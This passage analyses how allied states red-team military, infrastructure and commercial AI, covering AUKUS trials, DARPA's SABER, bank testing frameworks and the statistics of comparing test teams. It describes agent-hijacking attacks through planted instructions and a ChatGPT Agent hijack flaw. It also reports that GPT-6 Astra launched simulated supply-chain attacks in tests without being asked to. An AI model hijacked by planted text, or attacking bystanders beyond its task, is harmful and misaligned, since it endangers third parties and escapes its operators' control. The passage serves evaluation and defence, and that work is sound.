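The first AUKUS trial of AI, in April 2023, focused mainly on sharing models. It took place at Upavon airfield in southern England, with more than 70 military and civilian staff and contractors. Mixed teams from the three countries built models to find military vehicles, such as British tanks and an Eastern Bloc-designed personnel carrier, and ran the models on one another's drones. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) called it the first use of the countries' jointly developed AI on a coalition's autonomous systems. The teams also retrained models while the drones were in the air. Breaking Defense reported that they added new kinds of target, shared the updated models and retrained them for different missions.

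The published accounts describe no enemy trying to fool the models, so the trial provides little evidence of how well they would resist an attack. It does show that allied red-teamers will have to deal with models that crews can retrain in flight. Such a model may differ by the afternoon from the version that passed a test that morning, and each retraining gives an enemy another chance to insert false data.

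Later trials during the US Army's Project Convergence exercises took the sharing further. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said each nation used to train its own models on its own data for its own platforms, but the three could now mix any combination of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms. If each state supplied one of each, there would be 3⁴, or 81, combinations to test, compared with three when each used only its own. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*, Sablon also called it a huge milestone to collect data, train, test and adapt to an unexpected threat in under ten hours. A SABER experiment lasts seven days, so forces taking ten hours each time could retrain a model sixteen times before the red team finished testing it.

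This sharing already extends to aircraft in service. In December 2023 Dstl (2023), Britain's defence science laboratory, announced that British algorithms had processed data aboard American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time, to help hunt submarines. Britain was the owner state and the United States the user, whereas the usual worry is about allies depending on American systems. Dstl did not say whether either country had attacked the algorithms before they were used.

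The clearest public case of allied military red-teaming is the second AUKUS trial, TORVICE, which ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana training area in South Australia. Britain brought two Viking robotic vehicles, and the United States brought a Jeep and two Ford Raptors fitted with a self-driving system developed by the US Army, according to Savage's *AUKUS partners trial autonomous systems in Australia*. Some of the vehicles stood in for mobile missile launchers, though none carried weapons. While the vehicles carried out missions such as scouting a route, Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with their positioning and timing signals. The organisers wanted to know whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to their network.

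Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* gives the aim as identifying and resolving vulnerabilities, which distinguishes red-teaming from a demonstration. In a statement from the Australian Department of Defence (2024), Sablon spoke of "rigorous red teaming of our autonomous and AI systems". She had just mentioned the April trial, so she may have meant that rather than TORVICE, but the description fits TORVICE much better.

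TORVICE shows that one ally can attack the equipment of two others over several weeks and that all three will acknowledge it publicly. Australia provided the attackers, their equipment and a large, empty test area. The governments have not published how many missions failed, which attacks worked or what the owners changed afterwards. There is also no public record of what British and American testers had already found at home, so the Australians may have discovered serious new flaws or only confirmed known ones. The attacks were mostly on sensors and signals, so TORVICE provides no evidence about corrupted training data or hidden behaviour.

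AUKUS's largest recent event, an exercise called Maritime Big Play, instead tested how autonomous systems work alongside crewed ones. From 5 to 25 October 2026, the three navies tried out more than 40 technologies off southern California, with live firing in scenarios that covered strikes, resupply under threat and undersea warfare. Gerry Tighe, the exercise's American lead, described the goal as "seamless integration" of autonomous systems with the conventional fleet, according to The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems*. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* likewise says the exercises tested how the three countries' crewed and uncrewed systems operate together. The US Department of Defense's *'Maritime Big Play' in Pacific Demonstrates AUKUS Partner Compatibility* quotes officials describing an earlier edition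 in much the same terms.

Integration is worth testing, but successful integration can make a fooled model more dangerous, because its wrong label reaches every navy that shares the map. The US Navy did not name the technologies or say when it would share results, so some of the teams may have attacked one another's AI without announcing it. Public evidence suggests that since 2023 AUKUS has put more effort into connecting its AI systems than into attacking them to find weaknesses.

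### SABER and the crowdsourced pilot

SABER, the most ambitious public attempt to attack military AI in realistic conditions, is run by the United States alone. The 24-month program is due to include two nine-month exercises, the first with ground vehicles and the second with drones. Each exercise has four week-long experiments, and the first experiment uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. DARPA planned to begin in early November 2025 and asked bidders to budget for trips to Seattle and to West Point in New York State. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract on 4 May 2026. If the two years started then, the second exercise would end in early 2028. There are no known public results.

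The rules make it hard for allies to take part. A lead contractor must be an American organisation with at least three US citizens with SECRET clearances in key management posts, and everyone at the exercises needs the same clearance. Another contract, for $3.9 million, went to BAE Systems' electronics business, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. BAE's parent company is British, but that gives the British government no right to the findings.

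DARPA is looking for weaknesses first and has left repairs out of the programme, though the red team will tell the owners what it finds. It also wants a toolkit that others can use later, with attacks general enough to work on a variety of systems. Allies could benefit more from this toolkit than from the test results, because they could use it to test their own drones. But the United States would probably be slow to release a set of working attacks on military AI.

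Two of them may have a way in through the research agreement between DARPA and the British and Canadian defence ministries, under which the three are to develop, test and evaluate AI together. Besides their work on network defence, ITPro reports, they plan research on how people and AI work together, for example in sorting battlefield casualties. They also hope to speed up software certification. None of this commits them to red-teaming one another's systems, but it gives scientists from the three countries a reason to meet.

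The Pentagon has also tried the opposite approach, with many testers and little secrecy. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced in January 2025 that a crowdsourced pilot on military medicine had finished. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising doctors' notes and answering medical questions, and recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. A raw count can include duplicates and trivial faults, and it does not show how many would have harmed a patient.

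Crowdsourced red-teaming suits a medical chatbot because the testers need medical knowledge and the material need not be secret. An allied version would be easy to arrange, with army doctors from several countries using their own abbreviations and drug names. Crowdsourcing would work less well for the ship-recognition model. DARPA told bidders who asked about crowdsourcing that SABER's red-teaming would happen on site, which makes it hard to use remote testers. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the Pentagon should do its own red-teaming because outside companies can't fully reproduce its secret knowledge of threats. The same reasoning implies that the Pentagon can't fully reproduce an ally's knowledge.

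### American and British tests of company models

A general-purpose model has no single mission, so its testers start with a list of harms, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint results for two models they had tested before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI. Each institute ran its own tests. In the American hacking test, o1 solved 45% of 40 public challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Later models are far more capable, so these scores are now only of historical interest, but the practice of two governments examining the same unreleased model and dividing the work lasted.

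The two institutes worked more closely on a study of agent hijacking, the use of planted instructions to take control of an agent. The American institute described the study in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff tested a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent in a public set of simulated offices, banks and travel agencies, where the agent came across planted instructions while doing routine tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The American staff and red-teamers from the British institute then developed new attacks for this model, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time.

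A test that used only the standard attacks would have made the agent look about seven times safer than it was. This is the best published figure in favour of using skilled attackers rather than fixed tests. It is weaker evidence for joint testing, because the study compared new attacks with old ones, not a joint team with an American one. The American team might have reached 81% alone with a few more weeks.

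The same study shows why a test plan should specify the number of attempts. When the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of working, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded (1 − 0.43²⁵ is practically 100%). The tasks must therefore have varied in difficulty, with attacks succeeding quickly on some and almost never on others. Partners who share success rates should always state how many attempts each rate allowed.

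In 2025 the institutes tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on someone's behalf. OpenAI reported that September that the Americans had found two new security flaws. Combined with a hijacking attack, these could have let an intruder control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British team concentrated on the safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the cooperation worked, but its account is specific and includes some details that are unflattering to its product.

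Each institute therefore found flaws in its own area. Adding a second state increased the total amount of testing, which is valuable when a company wants to release a product within weeks. But because the two institutes tested different areas, OpenAI's account doesn't show that either would have found the flaws the other missed.

AISI has also tested American models on its own. In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks the model averaged 71.4%, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 68.6% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 at 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts. This shows allies that the model can complete such an attack, but ten attempts are too few to establish a 20% success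 rate, since a model with a true rate of 5% or 50% could produce the same result.

In AISI's simulations of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers although nobody had asked it to. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, so ordinary users would probably see this less often.

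This is good evidence that a partner state's testers can discover something important about a model they don't own. An armed force planning to give Astra access to its networks would want to know that the model may attack bystanders to finish a job. Still, this was one state's test. OpenAI or the American government may have seen the same behaviour first and not disclosed it, in which case Britain's contribution was to publish it.

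A small pilot in the ship-recognition case could supply the comparison that these tests lack, if A counted the flaws that only B found. But if A's team stopped work before B's testers arrived, the count would overstate B's contribution, because A's team might have found the same flaws with another month of work. A should therefore keep a few of its own testers working separately while B's team attacks, for the same number of hours, and credit B only with the flaws that A's testers miss.

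## Testing AI in infrastructure that several states depend on

State A can freeze the invented ship-recognition model, move it to a laboratory and ground its drones if a test goes badly. A company that runs a power grid can't do the same with its software, because people need electricity during the test. The company is usually private, so government testers need its permission. Its energy regulator may be able to order repairs but know little about foreign hackers, and the security agency that does know about them may have no power over the company. If two states tested a tool used by both their grids, the operator, regulator and security agency in each state would want a say, as would the tool's supplier.

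The damage can also cross a border. In September 2003 a fault on a Swiss power line led to a blackout across nearly all of Italy. The blackout did not involve AI, but an AI tool that several operators share could fail in several countries at once. The table gives hypothetical examples.

| Infrastructure | What the AI might do | What an attack could cause in another state |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Forecast demand and recommend which power stations to run | A shortage that spreads along a shared power line |
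| Port | Schedule cranes and berths | Late ships, including an ally's military supplies |
| Telecoms | Reroute traffic around faults | Lost calls and data on a cable that several states use |
| Shared cloud service | Monitor several companies' equipment from one data centre | Wrong readings for every operator that uses it |

### Guidance from allied cyber agencies

The most relevant advice is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from the Five Eyes countries, Germany and the Netherlands wrote together. CISA is the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a different body from CAISI. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as turbines and valves.

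The agencies recommend that operators test AI in stages. Operators start with equipment built for testing, then use a realistic copy of the system that may include real controllers. They try the AI on the live system only after enough of this testing. The agencies also recommend red-teaming the AI regularly. The advice is voluntary and written for companies, but an allied team could follow the same order. The main drawback of testing on a copy is that it may lack the old equipment and unusual settings of the real site.

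According to the agencies, predictive models are typically used close to the machinery, for instance to spot a failing pump, and language models in the offices. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A red team could check whether staff keep language models out of these decisions. For example, an engineer at a port might ask a chatbot how much weight a crane can lift in high wind, then type the answer into the crane's controls.

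Operators should decide in advance when to switch from the AI to ordinary automation or manual control. A red team should test this fallback too, because staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment by hand. In telecoms, testers could feed bad data to a copy of a traffic-routing model until engineers turn it off, then see how well the engineers route traffic without it.

Cloud services add a supplier that may be abroad. CISA and its partners warn that a foreign company may have to follow its government's orders even when they harm a customer's interests. The American ban that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how suddenly this can happen. Operators should therefore ask whether the AI works without a constant link to the supplier and whether they can disable it themselves. The agencies also prefer that operators send data out of the control network without giving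 the AI a way back in. A hacker who took over the AI could then give the operator bad advice but could not send commands to the machinery.

AI agents need tighter limits because they act as well as advise. On 1 May 2026 the Five Eyes agencies published 30 pages of guidance on agents, their first on the subject, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). An unsigned online summary, PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), reports that the agencies advise giving agents only low-risk tasks and never broad access to critical systems. If that summary is accurate, a port should not let an agent move ships between berths on its own. Testers could send such an agent shipping emails containing hidden instructions and count how often it tried to exceed its permissions. Some operators probably already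 use agents for higher-risk tasks, since CISA (2026) describes agents as increasingly common in mission-critical settings.

### How regulators test banks

Finance provides the closest working model, because its regulators already have hackers attack live systems that millions of people use. In threat-led testing, testers imitate a criminal group or state that would plausibly attack the bank being tested. British regulators have run these tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST, described in the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a voluntary framework modelled on CBEST, according to the website DORA TLPT.

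The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for the most important institutions. DORA has applied since January 2025 and takes precedence over TIBER-EU (ECB, 2025). Significant banks must take a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

The durations below come from the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* and the detailed EU rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*.

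| Step | United Kingdom (CBEST) | European Union (DORA) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | About 6 weeks, including hiring the testers | Up to 6 months after the authority orders the test |
| Threat intelligence | About 10 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Covert attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Replay with defenders | Interviews and a review workshop within those 14 weeks | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
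| Repair plan | About 4 weeks to finish the plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting the test reports |
| Attestation | No pass or fail | The authority confirms that the test followed the rules |

The British phases add up to about eight months, but the average test takes nine to twelve months. An EU test with the shortest permitted attack could take about 14 months if the bank used all the time allowed, plus the time the authority needs for its approvals.

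The bank and its regulator first agree which critical services the testers will attack. A small control team runs the test under a code name. Most of its members are the bank's own staff, so it is less neutral than the control team a joint military test would need. The regulator makes up for this by following every phase and, in the EU, approving the main documents. The testers also need legal permission to attack each system, or they could break Britain's Computer Misuse Act. Allied testers would probably face similar laws when they attacked a company in another state.

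Next, an outside company studies the bank and its likely attackers, and writes attack scenarios. The EU rules require the bank to use at least three, and only one may involve a threat that has not yet appeared. This limit keeps the tests realistic, but it would suit AI less well, because researchers have demonstrated many attacks on AI only in laboratories. Allies testing a new AI tool might want half of their scenarios to involve such attacks.

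The attack is covert because defenders who know about a test are more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them, for instance by giving them access to an internal network, so that they have time to try the later stages. It can also suspend the test if real damage looks likely. In a British test, the testers may stop at a point from which they could do damage. This would suit a power company, where testers could break into the live office network, show that they had reached the link to the control network, and continue on a copy.

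After the test, the defenders learn what happened, and in the EU both sides replay the attack together. They can also explore ideas the testers had no time for. If an AI tool were involved, the replay would show whether staff noticed its wrong answers and whether the data that caused them was in the logs.

The bank then writes a repair plan, which under EU rules must state the cause of each weakness, the remedy, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing. British regulators follow the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer. Finally, the EU authority attests that the bank carried out the test properly, but does not certify that the bank is secure.

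Published counts are incomplete. DORA TLPT reports more than 100 tests under TIBER-EU in its first six years, or about 17 a year across all participating countries. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* counts 469 successful attack tactics in 13 British tests, an average of 36 per test. The testers find weaknesses even in banks that regulators watch closely. Finding out whether the repairs worked would require comparing repeated tests of the same banks.

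### Joint tests, pooled tests and recognition

EU law allows several institutions to take a test together. In a joint test, they belong to the same group and share computer systems, or use the same technology company within a group. In a pooled test, they share an outside supplier, such as a cloud company, and at least one scenario must include the supplier's systems. Allies sharing an AI tool would need something closer to pooled testing, because a single customer may be unable to test the supplier thoroughly. The need is also growing in finance, where the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) links the sector's rising exposure to cyber threats with its greater reliance on cloud services, AI and connected suppliers.

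Under the EU rules, one national authority leads a test that involves several states, and the other authorities can observe or assign a test manager. If the test covers a single bank that operates across borders, the other authorities have 20 working days to express an interest. The lead authority may limit the number taking part if too many would slow the test down. Observers receive the scope, the summary of results, the repair plan and the attestation. Allies could copy most of this, but the other authorities send supervisors and no hackers, so a second state adds oversight but no attack skills.

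Recognition goes further, because one authority accepts another's test instead of ordering its own. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) aims to save effort by having authorities rely on other states' results and run joint tests. This is easier inside the EU because the same binding rules apply in every member state. British and EU regulators have to agree case by case. A bank can run one test for British and foreign authorities only if they all consent, and British regulators count it as a CBEST test only if it meets British minimum standards. A combined test looks feasible if the authorities plan for it from the start, since both frameworks require outside threat intelligence and attacks on live systems.

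### Why the Common Criteria arrangement has a limit

Governments have recognised one another's certificates for security products, such as firewalls, for more than twenty years. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against an international standard, the Common Criteria, and a government body certifies the result. Around thirty states have joined this arrangement, so a manufacturer can certify a firewall once and sell it in all of them.

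Member states accept the certificates only up to a stated level of assurance. The standard has seven levels, from simple tests of a product's functions up to mathematical proof of parts of its design. The general limit was level four until 2014, when the members lowered it to level two. They still accept certificates up to level four for types of product for which they have agreed detailed common requirements. A state may also refuse to recognise a certificate for a product that it would use to protect classified information.

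The limit exists mainly because higher levels depend more on the evaluator's skill. At level two, the evaluator looks for weaknesses that an attacker with basic abilities could exploit. At the top levels, the evaluator must study the product's inner workings and consider a highly capable attacker. Two good laboratories could reach different conclusions, and a foreign government would struggle to tell which was right. It might also suspect the other state of keeping quiet about a flaw that its own spies could use.

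A smaller group of European states went beyond the general limit on recognising one another's tests when it came to smart cards. Their laboratories had first agreed in detail how to attack the cards and how to rate the difficulty of each attack. Allies who want to recognise one another's AI tests would probably have to start the same way, by attacking some systems together.

### How far recognition could work for AI

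Test results for AI depend even more on who carries out the attacks, as the American and British study of agent hijacking showed. If suppliers could choose which state certified their tools, they would therefore have an incentive to choose the one with the weakest testers.

Recognition saves work by giving up the second team's attempt, and with it any flaws that only the second team would have found.

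A certificate also covers only one version in one set-up. If a tool were updated monthly and tested every three years, only one version in 36 would be tested. Even a tool that nobody updates can get worse as conditions change around it, which CISA and its partners call model drift. For example, a program that learned to forecast electricity demand before most households had electric cars might do badly a few years later, even though its version number and certificate were the same.

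Allies can't spend nine months jointly red-teaming every update. They could reasonably accept one another's results for checks that any competent tester would carry out the same way, such as whether the fallback starts on time or whether the tool still resists a fixed list of attacks. A computer could rerun many of these checks after each update. Joint red-teaming is worth the expense when a tool is new, when its supplier replaces the underlying model, or when the states' systems depend on one another, as power grids do.

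### An invented case: one dispatch tool, two grids

In an example separate from the ship-recognition case, states E and F each have a private grid operator, and a power line joins the two grids. Both operators use the same AI dispatch tool, which forecasts the next day's demand and solar power, then recommends which power stations to run. The supplier hosts the tool in a data centre in E and updates it monthly.

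Suppose an attacker tampers with the weather data so that the tool overestimates sunshine. An operator that follows the tool's advice will schedule 900 megawatts too little power. E has 1,000 megawatts of spare capacity and F has 700, and the line can carry whatever one needs to borrow from the other.

| Operators deceived | Shortfall (megawatts) | Spare capacity in both states (megawatts) | Result |
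|---|---|---|---|
| E only | 900 | 1,700 | E copes alone |
| F only | 900 | 1,700 | F borrows 200 from E |
| Both | 1,800 | 1,700 | 100 short, so some customers lose power |

If each state tested only its own operator, both operators would pass, and each regulator could recognise the other's certificate in good faith. But each state would have assumed in its test that the neighbour's operator was working normally. The two operators share a tool and a source of weather data, so one attack could deceive both on the same day.

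A pooled test could reveal this. E's energy regulator would lead because the supplier's computers are in E, and F's regulator would assign a test manager. The test would cover the tool, the weather data and the links to both control rooms. The two security agencies would help with the threat intelligence and agree in advance on a version of it that the private operators could read.

The testers could try to break into the supplier's live office network, but they would send false weather data only to a copy of the tool connected to simulators of both grids. Control-room staff would work ordinary training shifts on the simulators without knowing which day the attack would come. This would keep some of the surprise of a covert test without risking a blackout. The replay might show that F's staff had noticed the odd forecast but assumed that E's operator was dealing with it.

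The repair plan could include a second, simpler solar forecast from a separate source. If the two forecasts differed by more than 300 megawatts, the operator would use the simpler one. As long as the simpler forecast was accurate, an attacker could then hide at most 300 megawatts in each state, or 600 in total, which the spare capacity would easily cover. A lower threshold would be safer, but operators would have to disregard the tool's forecast on many ordinary cloudy days.

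Both regulators would sign the attestation, which would name the version of the tool, the weather source and the spare capacity in each state. After each monthly update, E's testers could repeat the recorded attacks on the simulators overnight, and F could accept their results. The two states would red-team the tool together again if the supplier rebuilt the forecasting model or an operator in a third state began to use the tool.

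## Comparing and combining the results of different teams

Suppose that in the invented ship-recognition case, B's and C's teams each make 200 attempts to get the same model to mistake a supply ship for a ferry. B's team succeeds 60 times (30%) and C's team 84 times (42%). C may have better attackers, but the teams may also have tested the model in different ways. The table lists the usual differences between tests, with invented examples.

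| Difference | How it could change the result |
|---|---|
| Version | The contractor retrained the ship model after B's test and before C's |
| Settings | B's computer shrinks each picture before the model processes it, which blurs painted stripes |
| Prompts | One team tells a language model to reason step by step, and the other asks only for an answer |
| Language | One team writes its requests in English and the other in Korean |
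| Tools | One team lets an AI agent run programs, and the other does not |
| Number of attempts | A pattern that works on 10% of tries has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten |
| Grading | B counts a success only if the wrong label lasts ten seconds, while C counts a single frame |

Civilian testers have measured how much several of these factors matter. The International Network of testing bodies has published three joint exercises, and two of its members ran another joint test in 2026.

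### Joint exercises from 2024 to 2026

| Exercise | Who took part | Models tested | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore, with advice from other members | Llama 3.1 405B | Public tests of maths, reading and languages |
| Languages, February 2025 | Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
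| Agents, July 2025 | The same nine | Two unnamed models in each part | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking challenges |
| Data leaks, June 2026 (not a Network exercise) | Singapore and South Korea | Three unnamed models | Twelve routine tasks, which each institute set up separately |

The pilot is now useful only for its lessons on method, because two of its three tests were probably already too easy for the model. The three teams gave Llama the same primary-school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore measured a score of 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. When the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different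 rules for picking out the final result. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

In the reading test, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. It recorded a score of 82.7 out of 100, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. A score therefore depends partly on how hard the testers worked, as does an attack success rate. The members discussed agreeing on methods before a test, and found it helpful to report the range of scores that different prompts produced.

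Only the American team tested languages in the pilot, and it wrote its examples of reasoning in English. Native speakers had a much bigger role in the February 2025 exercise, which Singapore led with Japan and Britain, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and used another model to grade the answers. Native speakers at the participating institutes then graded them too.

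*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grading model and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common reason was that the grading model accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Safety scores in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of those in English, so grading errors alone could have hidden a difference of that size in Japanese or created a false one.

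Graders can also disagree because their countries have different laws. Canadian graders pointed out that a request involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Allied forces with different rules on filming civilians could likewise disagree about whether a drone had failed. Vij and colleagues, who ran each test only once per language, recommend running every test several times, adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, and giving graders clearer guidance on borderline answers.

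Grading was harder still when the Network tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that people disagreed with one grading model on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with another on 23% to 41%. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but the grading models sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished.

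Even with perfect grading, a low attack success rate can reflect a model's lack of ability rather than its safety. Canadian testers found that instructions hidden in an agent's files or web pages worked less often in Farsi than in English. They concluded that the agents were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, not more careful, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) similarly describes a small model that reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not do so in Yoruba because it was not fluent in writing the language. Allies should therefore repeat failed attacks when a developer releases a more capable version.

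The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking part of the exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The others were Britain and Australia. They gave two models ten attempts at each of 119 challenges, then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference to the success rate, and the models solved almost no extra challenges when the amount of text they could use was doubled. One model did worse when its choice of words was more random. Seah and colleagues call this Model E in their results but Model F in their key findings. The detailed figures support Model E, so anyone who read only the key findings would identify the wrong model.

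Some settings mattered little, which is encouraging for allies because they will struggle to match every one. However, the testers tried only two models, and faults in the tests had larger effects. In one challenge, the instructions gave the wrong file name, causing four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test computers in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A joint red team with similar faults in its equipment could wrongly conclude that a model resists an attack when the attack never reached the model.

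*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise by the Network as of November 2026. It also found that the leading institutes always ran the models themselves, while Canada and Kenya had no documented runs in any of the three exercises. An institute that only grades another's outputs can catch grading errors but does not give the allies a second, independent test. The Network announced its first best-practice guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

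The June 2026 test by Singapore and South Korea is the best evidence of how much results can differ even when teams cooperate closely. The two countries' institutes agreed on the tasks, models, grading model and criteria, but built their test software separately (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). On six tasks designed by Singapore, one model did everything correctly and safely in 35 of 60 runs on Singapore's software and 21 of 60 on South Korea's. It handled sensitive data almost perfectly on both, so nearly all of the gap came from mistakes in carrying out the tasks.

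This model ranked first of three on Singapore's software and last on South Korea's when judged only on how often it made no such mistakes. A buyer who read only one set of results could easily choose the wrong model. Baek and colleagues do not identify what caused the difference in ranking. The two countries' software differed in how long a run could last, how the agent asked the user questions and whether some tools were real or simulated.

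The two institutes also counted runs differently on the tasks that South Korea had designed. Singapore left out five of the same model's 60 runs because they had reached a step limit, and reported 20 successes in 55 runs, or 36%. If it had counted those five runs as failures, the rate would have been 33%. Nobody was attacking the agents in this test. In a red-team exercise, differences in the attackers' skill would probably make the results vary more.

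### Comparing two success rates

To compare B's 30% with C's 42%, the allies should first ask whether luck could explain the gap. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary if the teams repeated their tests, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 200) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, on either side of the 12-point gap, so it runs from about 3 to 21 points. If both teams had the same true success rate, a gap of 12 points or more would occur about once in 80 such comparisons. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation.

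This does not mean that C's attackers are better, because different settings would produce the same numbers. More attempts would make the interval narrower but would not solve this problem. The teams could instead exchange attacks and have each set-up run both collections. The results might look like this:

| | On B's set-up | On C's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| B's attacks | 30% | 41% |
| C's attacks | 31% | 42% |

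Moving either team's attacks to C's set-up adds 11 points, while changing the attacks on the same set-up adds only one. In this example, nearly the whole gap comes from the set-up, perhaps because B's computer shrinks the pictures. The allies should find out which set-up is closer to the computer on the drone. They should not combine the results into 144 successes in 400 attempts, because the resulting 36% would describe neither set-up and would change if one team made more attempts.

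The interval of 3 to 21 points also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose each team painted only 20 patterns and photographed each of them ten times. If a pattern fools the model in one photograph, it will probably do so in the next. The same happens when testers reword one prompt ten times for a language model. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by

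1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of attempts with each pattern. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if results for the same pattern are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With *m* = 10 and an invented *ρ* of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. Each team's 200 attempts are then worth only about 71 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −4 and 28 points. Because it now includes zero, chance could plausibly explain the gap. Even a correlation of 0.08 would be enough to make the interval include zero.

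The remedy is to try more patterns and repeat each one less often. With 100 patterns photographed twice each and the same correlation, the interval would be about 2 to 22 points. The Network's hacking tests support this advice, since running ten attempts at each challenge instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty. The gap between Singapore and South Korea is also uncertain, because each side's 60 runs covered only six tasks.

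### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two teams can use the overlap between their lists of the flaws they found to estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose B's team finds 40 flaws in the ship-recognition model, C's team finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. C found 12 of B's 40 flaws, or 30%. If C also found 30% of all the flaws in the model, its own 30 flaws imply a total of

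40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws out of an estimated 100, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only 12 flaws. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 65 to 130 for the total, so about 7 to 72 flaws could remain undiscovered.

The calculation is valid only under certain assumptions:

- Both teams tested the same version, and nobody repaired a flaw between the two tests.
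- Finding a flaw did not make one team more or less likely to find it if the other had.
- Each team was equally likely to find every flaw.
- The teams correctly recognised when they had found the same flaw.

Teams with the same training will usually break the second and third assumptions. Suppose the model really has 100 flaws, and that B's and C's testers took the same course, which taught them to find 40 of these. B finds 36 of the 40 familiar flaws and only 4 of the other 60. C finds 27 familiar flaws and 3 others. The lists are as long as before, but now about 24 flaws are likely to be on both. The formula gives a total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams know of 46 flaws, so only 4 seem to remain, when 54 actually do.

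This error is dangerous because a large overlap between teams' findings looks like reassuring agreement. Similarity between teams makes an extra team less useful, as in the calculation of group size, and also makes the work look more complete than it is. Differences in how hard flaws are to find have much the same effect, even among teams with different training, because all the teams will tend to find the easy ones. A high estimate of the number of remaining flaws is therefore safer to rely on than a low one.

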